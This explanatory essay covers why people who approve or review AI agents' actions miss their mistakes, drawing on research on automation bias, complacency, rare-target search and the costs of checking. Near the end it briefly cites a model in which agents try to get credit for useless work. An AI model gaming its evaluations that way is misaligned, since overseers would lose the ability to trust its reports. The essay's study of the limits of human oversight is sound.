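# Automation bias and unread confirmations: why users miss the mistakes of AI agents, and why late discovery can rule out repair

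## AI agents, approvals and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on a user's behalf, rather than only producing text. Agents delete files, send messages, spend money and change databases. They sometimes make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is for the user to approve an action before the agent carries it out or to check the work afterwards, but users often miss the mistakes. Psychologists and engineers were studying the same failure in pilots, plant operators and computer users long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from their work.

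### What an agent does with a request

An AI agent combines a large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot, with connections that let the model run commands, open web pages or write to a database. Passi and Singh (2026) call these connections an action layer in *The Oversight Fallacy*. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model interprets it and breaks it into steps. After the action layer carries out a step, the model reads the result and changes the plan if something unexpected turned up. This can go on for hours without further input from the user.

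When users delegate a task to an agent, they also delegate some of the judgement it requires. Someone who asks for a tidier customer list hasn't said which customers can be removed, so the agent has to decide. Passi and Singh call the difference between the request and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The model can misinterpret the goal when it makes the plan, and a sound plan can still fail during execution, for instance when a tool fails.

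When a chatbot misreads a request, the user can usually discard the wrong answer, and nothing else has changed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that when an agent misreads a request, it changes something outside the conversation, and a deleted record or a completed payment may be hard or impossible to take back. The agent's later steps then build on the mistake. The agent also tends not to record what it didn't know when it went ahead, so there is no obvious moment at which a person could have objected. One failure they cite, from a list by Microsoft's AI Red Team, is an agent that deletes an entire database table when the user asked it to "get rid of" one record.

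### The ski customers

In an invented example, a sports shop sells bicycles all year and skis from November to February. On 1 September, the owner asks an agent to delete inactive customer records. The agent takes "inactive" to mean no orders for six months. This rule doesn't distinguish the shop's regular ski customers, who last bought something in the winter, from people who moved away years ago. A confirmation dialog appears with the question "Delete 1,200 customer records with no order since 1 March?" The owner approves, the database deletes the records, and the agent reports that the task is complete.

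The shop keeps each backup for 30 days. In early November, the owner goes to write to the ski customers about the new season and finds that their records are gone from the database. The last backup that contained them expired at the beginning of October.

The mistake in this story is a silent error, meaning one that produces no error message and passes the checks in place. No software malfunctioned at any point.

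### Where the owner could have caught it

The earliest chance is plan approval, when the user makes one decision on the agent's whole plan before it starts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that blocks edits until the user approves a plan, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. Some other agents also let the user rewrite the plan, and *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) gives several examples. In the shop, a written plan would probably have contained the line "find customers with no order in the past six months", and the owner could have corrected it with a few words. But someone would have had to read the line and think of skis. *Waypoint* (2026) cautions that a user's approval of such a plan does not establish how carefully the user reviewed it.

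A permission prompt is a dialog in which an agent asks the user to approve one action before carrying it out. Designers differ on how often these prompts should appear. Claude Code's manual mode shows them before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task, which would cover the deletion of 1,200 records.

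The owner did get an accurate prompt, which gave the number of records and the rule that selected them. It didn't show who those people were. That information was in the order history and the owner's own memory. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a problem that agents add to the older ones with consent dialogs, since the information a user needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Reading the prompt more carefully would therefore not necessarily have saved the ski customers. The owner would have had to stop and ask who was on the list, and nothing in the prompt suggested that question.

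Many users now see few approval prompts. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by noting that users approved 97% of prompts anyway. The company still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. When no prompt appears and the second model misses a mistake, a person has to catch it at some other point or not at all.

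Users can catch an agent's mistakes while it is still working. Agents show an action trace, which is a record of steps, reasons and screenshots, and usually offer a button to pause or take over. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button is no help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. The user also needs enough time to react. Someone watching an agent fill in a long web form has time to step in, but a database can delete 1,200 rows before the user finishes reading the message about the deletion.

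The owner could also have checked the finished result by searching the customer list that evening for two or three familiar names from the winter. On finding them missing, the owner could have restored the backup the next morning. Review at this stage is too late to prevent a mistake but often early enough to undo it. Some actions can no longer be undone by then, such as sending a message that the customer has already read.

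Passi and Singh's diagram of the places for review ends at the agent's output. A mistake missed there remains and may eventually have consequences that somebody notices. The owner noticed in November because somebody needed an address; by then, nobody was checking the agent's work.

### Names for what goes wrong

Two months passed between the click and the discovery. Several human tendencies could explain the click, and researchers distinguish between them, partly because the remedies differ.

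Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the available information oneself, as drivers do when they follow the satnav and stop reading road signs. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied the effect in simulated flight tasks, and her report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error it can lead to. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation despite available contrary evidence. For example, a driver follows the satnav into a street past a no-entry sign. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a driver passes the sign for a new, lower speed limit without slowing down because the satnav, with its old map, gave no alert.

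A permission prompt can lead to both commission and omission errors. It acts as a recommendation to go ahead, since the agent has proposed the action, and it usually carries no warning of a problem. The ski shop's owner approved the proposal even though contrary evidence was a few clicks away in the order history, which makes the approval a commission error. The owner also left the list alone through September because nothing on the screen suggested a problem, which was closer to an omission error.

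Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate warrants, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. For example, someone whose bank has paid the household bills automatically for six years without a mistake might stop opening the statements, and then fail to notice that the electricity company charged them twice every month from March to August. Checking a reliable system less is often sensible, so an observer who sees a person skip a check can't tell whether that person is complacent without knowing how often the system fails and how much harm a failure would do.

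Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. For example, people who move in beside a railway stop noticing the trains. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, applies the idea to computer warnings and defines it as "decreased response to repeated stimulation". The standard definition in psychology is narrower. It excludes cases in which the senses or muscles are simply tired, according to *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research. People beside the railway can still hear normally, and their response can recover, so the trains may seem loud again after a fortnight away.

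Automation bias and habituation can occur separately. An owner who distrusts the agent may still click through its eightieth prompt of the day because of habituation. Another may read every prompt in full but accept the agent's definition of "inactive", assuming the computer has some reason for it. Larger type or a red border might help the first owner but would do little for the second, who has already read the text.

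Detection delay is the time between a mistaken action and the moment someone recognises the mistake. If a freezer door doesn't quite shut on Friday evening and somebody finds the puddle on Sunday morning, the delay is a day and a half. The recovery window is the time after an action during which its effects can still be undone or repaired. If a phone keeps deleted photos for a few weeks before erasing them, the recovery window is a few weeks. In the shop, the detection delay was about two months and the recovery window was 30 days, though the window is longer if the owner can rebuild the list from old invoices.

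In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners wanted to know whether an agent's action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. They can't learn any of this from a permission system that only allows or blocks actions.

### Where the research began

Much of this research began with people whose job was to watch machines. Airlines and regulators automated cockpits largely because they attributed many accidents to human error, and Skitka and colleagues, working with NASA, then investigated whether the new equipment caused errors of its own. Other researchers studied control rooms in chemical plants and power stations during the same period. Research on computer security warnings, by contrast, concerned ordinary users who dismissed the warnings while they had something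 else to get done. Most people who approve an agent's actions are in the same position.

The best-known argument from the control rooms is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge wrote that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But Bainbridge read the evidence as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop watching closely once the equipment has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

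Bainbridge thought another difficulty was more serious. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but then asks the operator to confirm that the computer is doing the job properly. The computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. If the computer is there because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear on what basis the operator could overrule it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Meanwhile, the skills the operator would need in an emergency fade from lack of use.

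In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents. They describe the evidence that the irony extends to agents as still emerging. They add that the person who oversees an agent is usually also its user, a complication that the control room didn't have. A plant operator is paid to monitor the plant, whereas the owner of the sports shop delegated the clean-up to avoid spending the afternoon on it, and every minute of checking reduces the time saved.

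The parallel is also inexact in other ways. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, while an agent tends to produce a long, fast stream of steps that Mitchell and colleagues think users often cannot keep up with. The agent is also not better placed than its overseer in every respect. It can go through 1,200 records faster than the owner can read one, but nobody had told it what the owner knows, that people who buy skis in January come back in November.

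## Following wrong advice and missing what the machine does not flag

### Experiments with pilots and students

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put crews in a flight simulator and gave them an emergency in which they had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged and shut it down. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 75% of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper.

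In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits fly simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five indicators besides the warning display could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the display showed a fire that none of those indicators confirmed, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The pilots also missed 55% of the problems that the automation did not report.

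Some pilots defended the shutdown by recalling other indicators that had confirmed the fire, though there had been none. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory and attributes it to a tendency to see what one expects to see, which experience can encourage. A pilot with a phantom memory will sincerely say that the instruments agreed, so asking people afterwards whether they checked is a poor way to find out.

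The 1998 flights had no comparison group without automation, and perhaps any busy pilot would have missed some of those problems. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using 80 students and a much simpler simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for 100 events that called for a button press. Half the students also had a computer that announced events and told them what to press, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

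Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. If anything, the 41% is too low, because the experimenters counted any button press as noticing the event, even a press of the wrong button. Students followed the computer's wrong instructions about 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The computer was still useful. According to Skitka's report to NASA, on the 88 events where the computer worked properly, students who had it got 83 right on average and students without it got 72. Over all 100 events, the averages were 89 and 84. The abstract of the 1999 paper says the unaided students did better, which is true only of the events where the computer failed. But these scores count every error equally. Shutting down a working engine is far worse than forgetting a radio call, so an aid that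 raises the average score may still do more harm than good if its few failures fall on the decisions where errors are most serious.

### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

Skitka and colleagues gave three main explanations for this behavior. One is that people save effort where they can, and reading an instruction is easier than scanning four gauges and a map. Another is that they treat the computer as an authority because they think it is smarter than they are. The third is that they may feel the computer shares responsibility for the task and try less hard, as people do in groups. Aviation Today gives the example that people clap more loudly alone than in a crowd.

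The students' reports don't much support the effort explanation. Those with the computer found the session as hard as the others did, and they steered no better, although any attention the computer freed should have improved their steering. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) provide better evidence in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system and counted the checks the students made before accepting a computer's diagnosis. For faults that took only two readings to verify, students made 98% of the necessary checks. For the hardest faults, which also required them to try some control actions, they made 91%. Most of the shortfall came from students whose computer would carry out the repair once they confirmed. They looked at the readings but tended to skip the control actions.

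More evidence counts against the authority explanation. In the 1999 experiment, the students followed the computer over gauges they knew to be perfect, even though they guessed it was right only about 82% of the time. It was actually right about 94% of the time. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. If a colleague's bad advice does the same damage, the computer's special authority can't fully explain why people follow wrong advice.

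Students who agreed that the computer let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). But they answered after the session, so they may have been accurately describing what they had just done. Skitka also compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds. Loafing would explain why a second person didn't help, but the co-pilots also had 75 two-digit multiplications to work through during the flight, which would explain it just as well.

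All three explanations could be partly right, and none of them describes what a person actually does in the seconds before following bad advice.

### Not checking, discounting, and looking without seeing

Someone who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and believed the machine anyway. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each with a stated reliability for the computer and the gauges. On average the students favoured neither source and went with whichever was more reliable. Skitka took this to suggest that people weigh contrary evidence sensibly once they have it, so that commission errors come mostly from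 failing to look.

I'd expect a written scenario to flatter people, however, since it puts the evidence into a sentence and asks them to think about it.

 

Manzey and colleagues logged every reading that students checked. Their life-support system hid each reading until a student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds. When something broke, an alarm lit up, and three of the four groups of 14 students also got a diagnosis from the computer. The researchers had trained all the students for hours and had told those who would get diagnoses to check them. After 18 correct diagnoses, the computer gave a wrong one.

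Of the 42 students with a computer, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't simply too hard. Surprisingly, according to the log, 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the computer was wrong. Students who caught the mistake had slowed down over the readings that didn't fit, while those who followed the computer had spent no longer on each reading than they did when its diagnosis was correct.

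The researchers then ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out what those people had been doing. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them (55%) hadn't opened all the readings they needed. Four (36%) had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen, which Manzey and colleagues call looking without seeing. Only one (9%) knew that the readings contradicted the computer but discounted them, and could give no clear reason.

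Three of the four who looked without seeing remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which it would have been if the computer's diagnosis had been right. It was actually much lower. This closely resembles the pilots' phantom memories. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had comparable gaps in their recall.

Only eleven people made the error, so two or three different students would have changed these percentages a good deal. Half of the 88 had already seen the computer fail once, and they made only two of the eleven errors. Still, both experiments suggest that people seldom overrule evidence they have taken in, and that many open the evidence without taking it in. The owner of the sports shop might have opened the order history, scrolled through a page of January ski sales and still seen the lapsed customers that the agent had described. A log showing that a user opened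 a file before approving a change is weak evidence that the user read the file.

Correct diagnoses helped these students. With the computer they identified nearly 100% of the ordinary faults, compared with about 91% in the group without one, and they found faults faster and reported less workload. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who gave pilots a computer aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Compared with having no aid, pilots made better decisions when the aid was accurate and worse ones when it was inaccurate. An inaccurate aid did more harm when it recommended a response than when it only showed where the ice was. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, students followed the wrong diagnosis at similar rates whether the computer only diagnosed the fault (43%), also listed the repairs (50%) or offered to carry them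 out (36%). With 14 students in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up.

### The dispute over complacency

Some safety researchers reject the term "complacency". Sidney Dekker and David Woods in 2002, and Dekker and Erik Hollnagel in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), argued that such terms are folk models, or everyday labels that pass for scientific explanations. For example, an investigator might conclude that a pilot missed a warning because the pilot was complacent, then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. The label adds nothing to the fact it was meant to explain, no observation could disprove it, and it puts the fault in the pilot's character.

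In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against the same charge. They argued that researchers can measure these things through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, separately from how well the person performs. A theory that uses them makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

The life-support experiments bear this out fairly well. Manzey and colleagues decided in advance which readings a careful operator would need and counted how many each student opened, regardless of what happened next. The measure is therefore not circular, because a student could score as complacent and still get the right answer, and many did. Almost all the students who had never seen the computer fail skipped some checks, but only a minority of them followed its wrong diagnosis. The objection from Dekker and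 his co-authors is stronger for accident reports, where the investigator often has only the mistake to go on. An investigator with only the outcomes of the second experiment might well have called all eleven students complacent, including the five who had opened every reading they needed.

### Doctors given wrong advice by AI

Most of the recent experiments come from medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

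*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so years of practice gave only partial protection. These figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic, because the product didn't exist and a hospital would be unlikely to keep one that was wrong 30% of the time.

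Studies with language models have found smaller effects. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice clinical questions. Each doctor first answered alone, then saw the answer of an assistant called CORA and the sources it cited. The doctor judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

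Those 23 reversals are about 3% of the study's 736 decisions. The share is small partly because in most of the 736, either CORA was right or the doctor was already wrong, so wrong advice could not have replaced a right answer. In the 48 decisions where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctors kept their own answer only 65% of the time. Anyone comparing studies of automation bias needs to account for this, because the same behaviour can look negligible or alarming depending on which decisions the researchers count in the total.

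When the doctors judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign misleading citations at random, a doctor who was already half persuaded may have read the sources more generously. Even so, this looks like a kind of error that could not have occurred in the life-support experiments, where the readings were always accurate and a student who took them in would see that the computer was wrong. A language model that cites sources also selects the evidence the doctor uses to check it, so a doctor can read that evidence attentively and become more convinced of a wrong answer.

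In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice did slightly more harm than good among the experts who changed their minds. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, where the threshold that mattered was 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments they crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, correcting 29 errors but overturning 38 correct judgements. The paper's automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 as a share of all 560 assessments, so it is comparable with CORA's 3% but not with the mammography figures. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

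In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. Biased lists removed much of that improvement. Explanations don't reliably protect people from biased advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

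*AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, who tested doctors with an AI that gave either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional reference materials did. Neither was clearly better than the AI working alone, which weakens the case for counting on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

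## Why people check less when errors are rare

The tools that people keep using seldom fail. That leaves fewer mistakes to catch, but people miss a larger share of them.

### Monitoring a machine that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work at a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand, managed the fuel and monitored a set of gauges. An automatic routine was supposed to detect malfunctions on the gauges, and the participants had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed the same for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

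People with the variable routine caught 82% of its failures, while people with the constant one caught 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied.

For some people in the constant group, the routine performed consistently poorly, so the result is about steady performance at least as much as rare errors. People seem to stop looking closely after watching a machine perform at the same level for 20 minutes, whether it performs well or badly.

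The competing tasks matter because people can't look everywhere at once. They see the aircraft drift within seconds if they neglect the steering, but usually nothing happens if they neglect the gauges, so the gauges are the obvious place to save attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Most people who approve an agent's actions also have competing tasks.

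Several failures in half an hour is still a lot. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman reduced this to one failure per session. Participants who had other tasks often missed it, and fewer people caught it late in a session than early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also tested whether people would notice a single failure, but over three sessions. As the system became more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well. They also did worse when the displays were harder to monitor. An experiment with one failure gives each person only one chance to notice it, so it can show how a group performs but not whether a particular participant was careless or unlucky.

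In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. In Bailey and Scerbo's experiments, monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system. This may be because people who practice with a reliable system mostly see it succeed, so they learn little about what its failures look like.

### Searching for rare things

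People also miss rare things when no automation is involved. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

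In an example from one of Wolfe's talks, a typical participant misses about four of 20 bags with weapons when they are in a pile of 40, but eight or nine when the same 20 bags are in a pile of 1,000 (WBUR, 2011).

Wolfe's explanation was that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested whether those people fail to see the target. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects in 1,400 pictures. Half the participants could press a key to take back their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Before corrections, both groups had missed about the same number, so many participants must have realised a moment too late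 that they had pressed the wrong key.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. With ten people in each group, the rise from 4% to 10% was too small to rule out chance, though it could still be real. Participants answered in under three seconds, whereas radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that hasty keypresses explain missed tumours, but haste seems more likely to explain mistaken clicks on permission prompts. A user who notices the problem just after clicking can still prevent the damage if the software waits a few seconds before acting, but not if the agent has already started deleting records.

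In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs later analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game and found a much larger effect for extremely rare items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may account for some of the gap.

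The same problem could affect people who review an agent's work, because mistakes come in many kinds and each kind is rarer than mistakes overall. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 actions might misread a word like "inactive" only once in 100,000 actions.

### Poorer judgement or a stricter standard

A reviewer who starts to miss more mistakes may have become worse at telling good actions from bad ones, or more reluctant to say that something is wrong. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately.

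The theory assumes that every action gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is a mistake. Bad actions give more evidence on average than good ones, but some good actions look worse than some bad ones. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, or c, is how much evidence the reviewer requires before objecting, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A smoke alarm with a better sensor has a higher sensitivity. If the owner adjusts the alarm so that burnt toast no longer sets it off, the criterion is higher, and the alarm may stay silent during a small fire.

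Both measures require the false alarm rate as well as the hit rate, which is the share of real targets that people report:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, when half the pictures contained a tool, people without the correction key found an average of 90% of the tools and wrongly reported one in 0.70% of the other pictures. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, they found 69% and gave false alarms on 0.06%. Misses tripled, but sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 3.74 to 3.73, while the criterion (c) became stricter, rising from 0.59 to 1.37. The close match in sensitivity is partly luck, since each false alarm rate comes from only six or seven keypresses. The calculation also can't distinguish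 whether people wanted more evidence before reporting a tool or saw the tool but pressed the usual key too quickly, because either would raise c.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, too little to distinguish from no change. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because they lacked the necessary data.

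The shift was larger in studies where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An agent's user gets similar feedback whenever the agent reports that a task is complete and nothing bad follows. But the agent gives the same report after a silent error. As far as the owner of the sports shop could tell on 1 September, approving the deletion had been the right decision.

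A stricter criterion can be sensible. If bad actions are rare, most actions that look suspicious are actually fine, and a reviewer who objects to all of them wastes a lot of time. The theory also gives the best place to set the criterion. If correct decisions cost nothing, the reviewer should object whenever the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad action as from a good one, where p is the proportion of bad actions and

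β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The best value of c is then the natural logarithm of β divided by d′.

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, and missing a mistake is 100 times as bad as objecting to a good action. If one action in 100 is bad, β is about 1 and the best criterion, c, is about 0. With that criterion, the reviewer catches 84% of the bad actions and objects to 16% of the good ones. If the agent improves so that only one action in 1,000 is bad, β rises to about 10 and the best c rises to 1.15. With that criterion, the reviewer catches 44% of the bad actions and objects to fewer than 2% of the good ones.

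When the agent improves, even an ideal reviewer starts to miss more than half of the agent's mistakes. The number of missed mistakes still falls, from about 16 to about 6 per 10,000 actions.

### The case for skimming

Signal detection theory assumes that the reviewer has already looked at the evidence, but looking takes time that isn't always worth spending.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made this argument about computer security. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users each year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages slightly less than one second a day per user. A daily precaution that takes longer than this wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. Herley estimated that if users spent one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would cost about 100 times as much as all the losses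 from phishing. As far as Herley could determine, every certificate warning users saw was a false alarm.

The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. Reading one is worthwhile only if

probability of a mistake × chance of catching it × loss if missed > cost of reading

Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a prompt properly, one action in 1,000 is bad, and a careful reader catches 80% of the bad ones. Reading 1,000 prompts then takes about five and a half hours and prevents 0.8 mistakes on average. Reading is worthwhile only if a mistake would set the user back more than about seven hours of work. A person who skims prompts about small edits to a draft is probably making the right choice.

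*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about programmers who review an agent's code. Checking a change thoroughly means reading every altered part, working out what it was meant to do and running the tests, while approving it takes one click. If a missed defect seems unlikely to cause much trouble, a shallow review can be rational "even for someone who intends to be careful".

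The seven-hour threshold may be too low. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents, but counts only the additional mistakes that a more thorough check would catch. Suppose a three-second skim catches 30% of bad actions. The other 17 seconds of reading then raise the catch rate by 50 percentage points, and are worthwhile only if a mistake would set the user back more than about nine and a half hours. The rule also leaves out new errors that arise after the check, such as a tool failure.

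Catching a mistake also creates work. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. Checking can also get harder as it goes deeper, because the obvious errors are easy to find and the remaining ones may require an independent calculation or an expert. This suggests that the best choice will often be a moderately careful check rather than a full review or an automatic click.

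### Where the argument breaks down

Users have to guess the numbers in this calculation, and they have little evidence about the error rate. Someone who approves 1,000 actions from an agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of encountering no mistakes. Someone who has seen 300 good actions in a row can't confidently rule out an error rate of one in 100. At that rate, reading a prompt saves time on average if a mistake would lose the user more than 42 minutes, compared with seven hours at one in 1,000. Silent errors make the agent seem even more reliable, because the user counts them as successes. But people can also underestimate reliability, as the students in Skitka's flight experiment did with their computer.

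An average loss can also be misleading. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 prompts concern actions that would take an hour to fix if they went wrong, and the other ten concern actions that could each lose the user 200 hours. The average loss is about three hours, so reading all 1,000 prompts isn't worthwhile. But reading just the ten takes 200 seconds and saves 1.6 hours on average. The cost-benefit argument therefore supports skimming the 990 and reading the ten, provided the user can tell at a glance which is which. Some losses are also worth preventing even when prevention takes more than it saves on average. Most people who insure their houses will pay more in premiums than they ever claim, but they buy insurance because they couldn't afford to lose the house. A small business might reasonably protect its only customer list for the same reason.

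Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, found that well-placed checks can save more time than they take. Their model schedules checks during a long task by weighing each interruption against the work that the agent would otherwise have to redo. In a test with 48 people, this reduced completion time by about 14% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. However, the participants had mistakes to repair, and a check is worth the time much less often when mistakes are rare. The model also counts only the time needed to fix a mistake, so it doesn't cover damage that extra time can't undo.

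Somebody else often bears the loss when a user misses an error. Herley's users could reasonably ignore advice about bank fraud partly because banks refunded almost all the stolen money. Likewise, an employee spends 20 seconds of their own working day reading a prompt, but most of the harm from a bad action may fall on the employer or its customers. If the employee bears only a tenth of the loss, reading the prompt is in their own interest only when the total loss exceeds about 70 hours of work. Skimming can then be rational for the employee but bad overall.

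People can also check too much, as the economic model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) suggests. In the model, firms can pay for tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for useless work. They may buy too much of this testing because when they all test more, wages rise and each firm gains less than it expected. The case for extra testing is stronger when firms share a common risk, since testing then also makes losses less likely.

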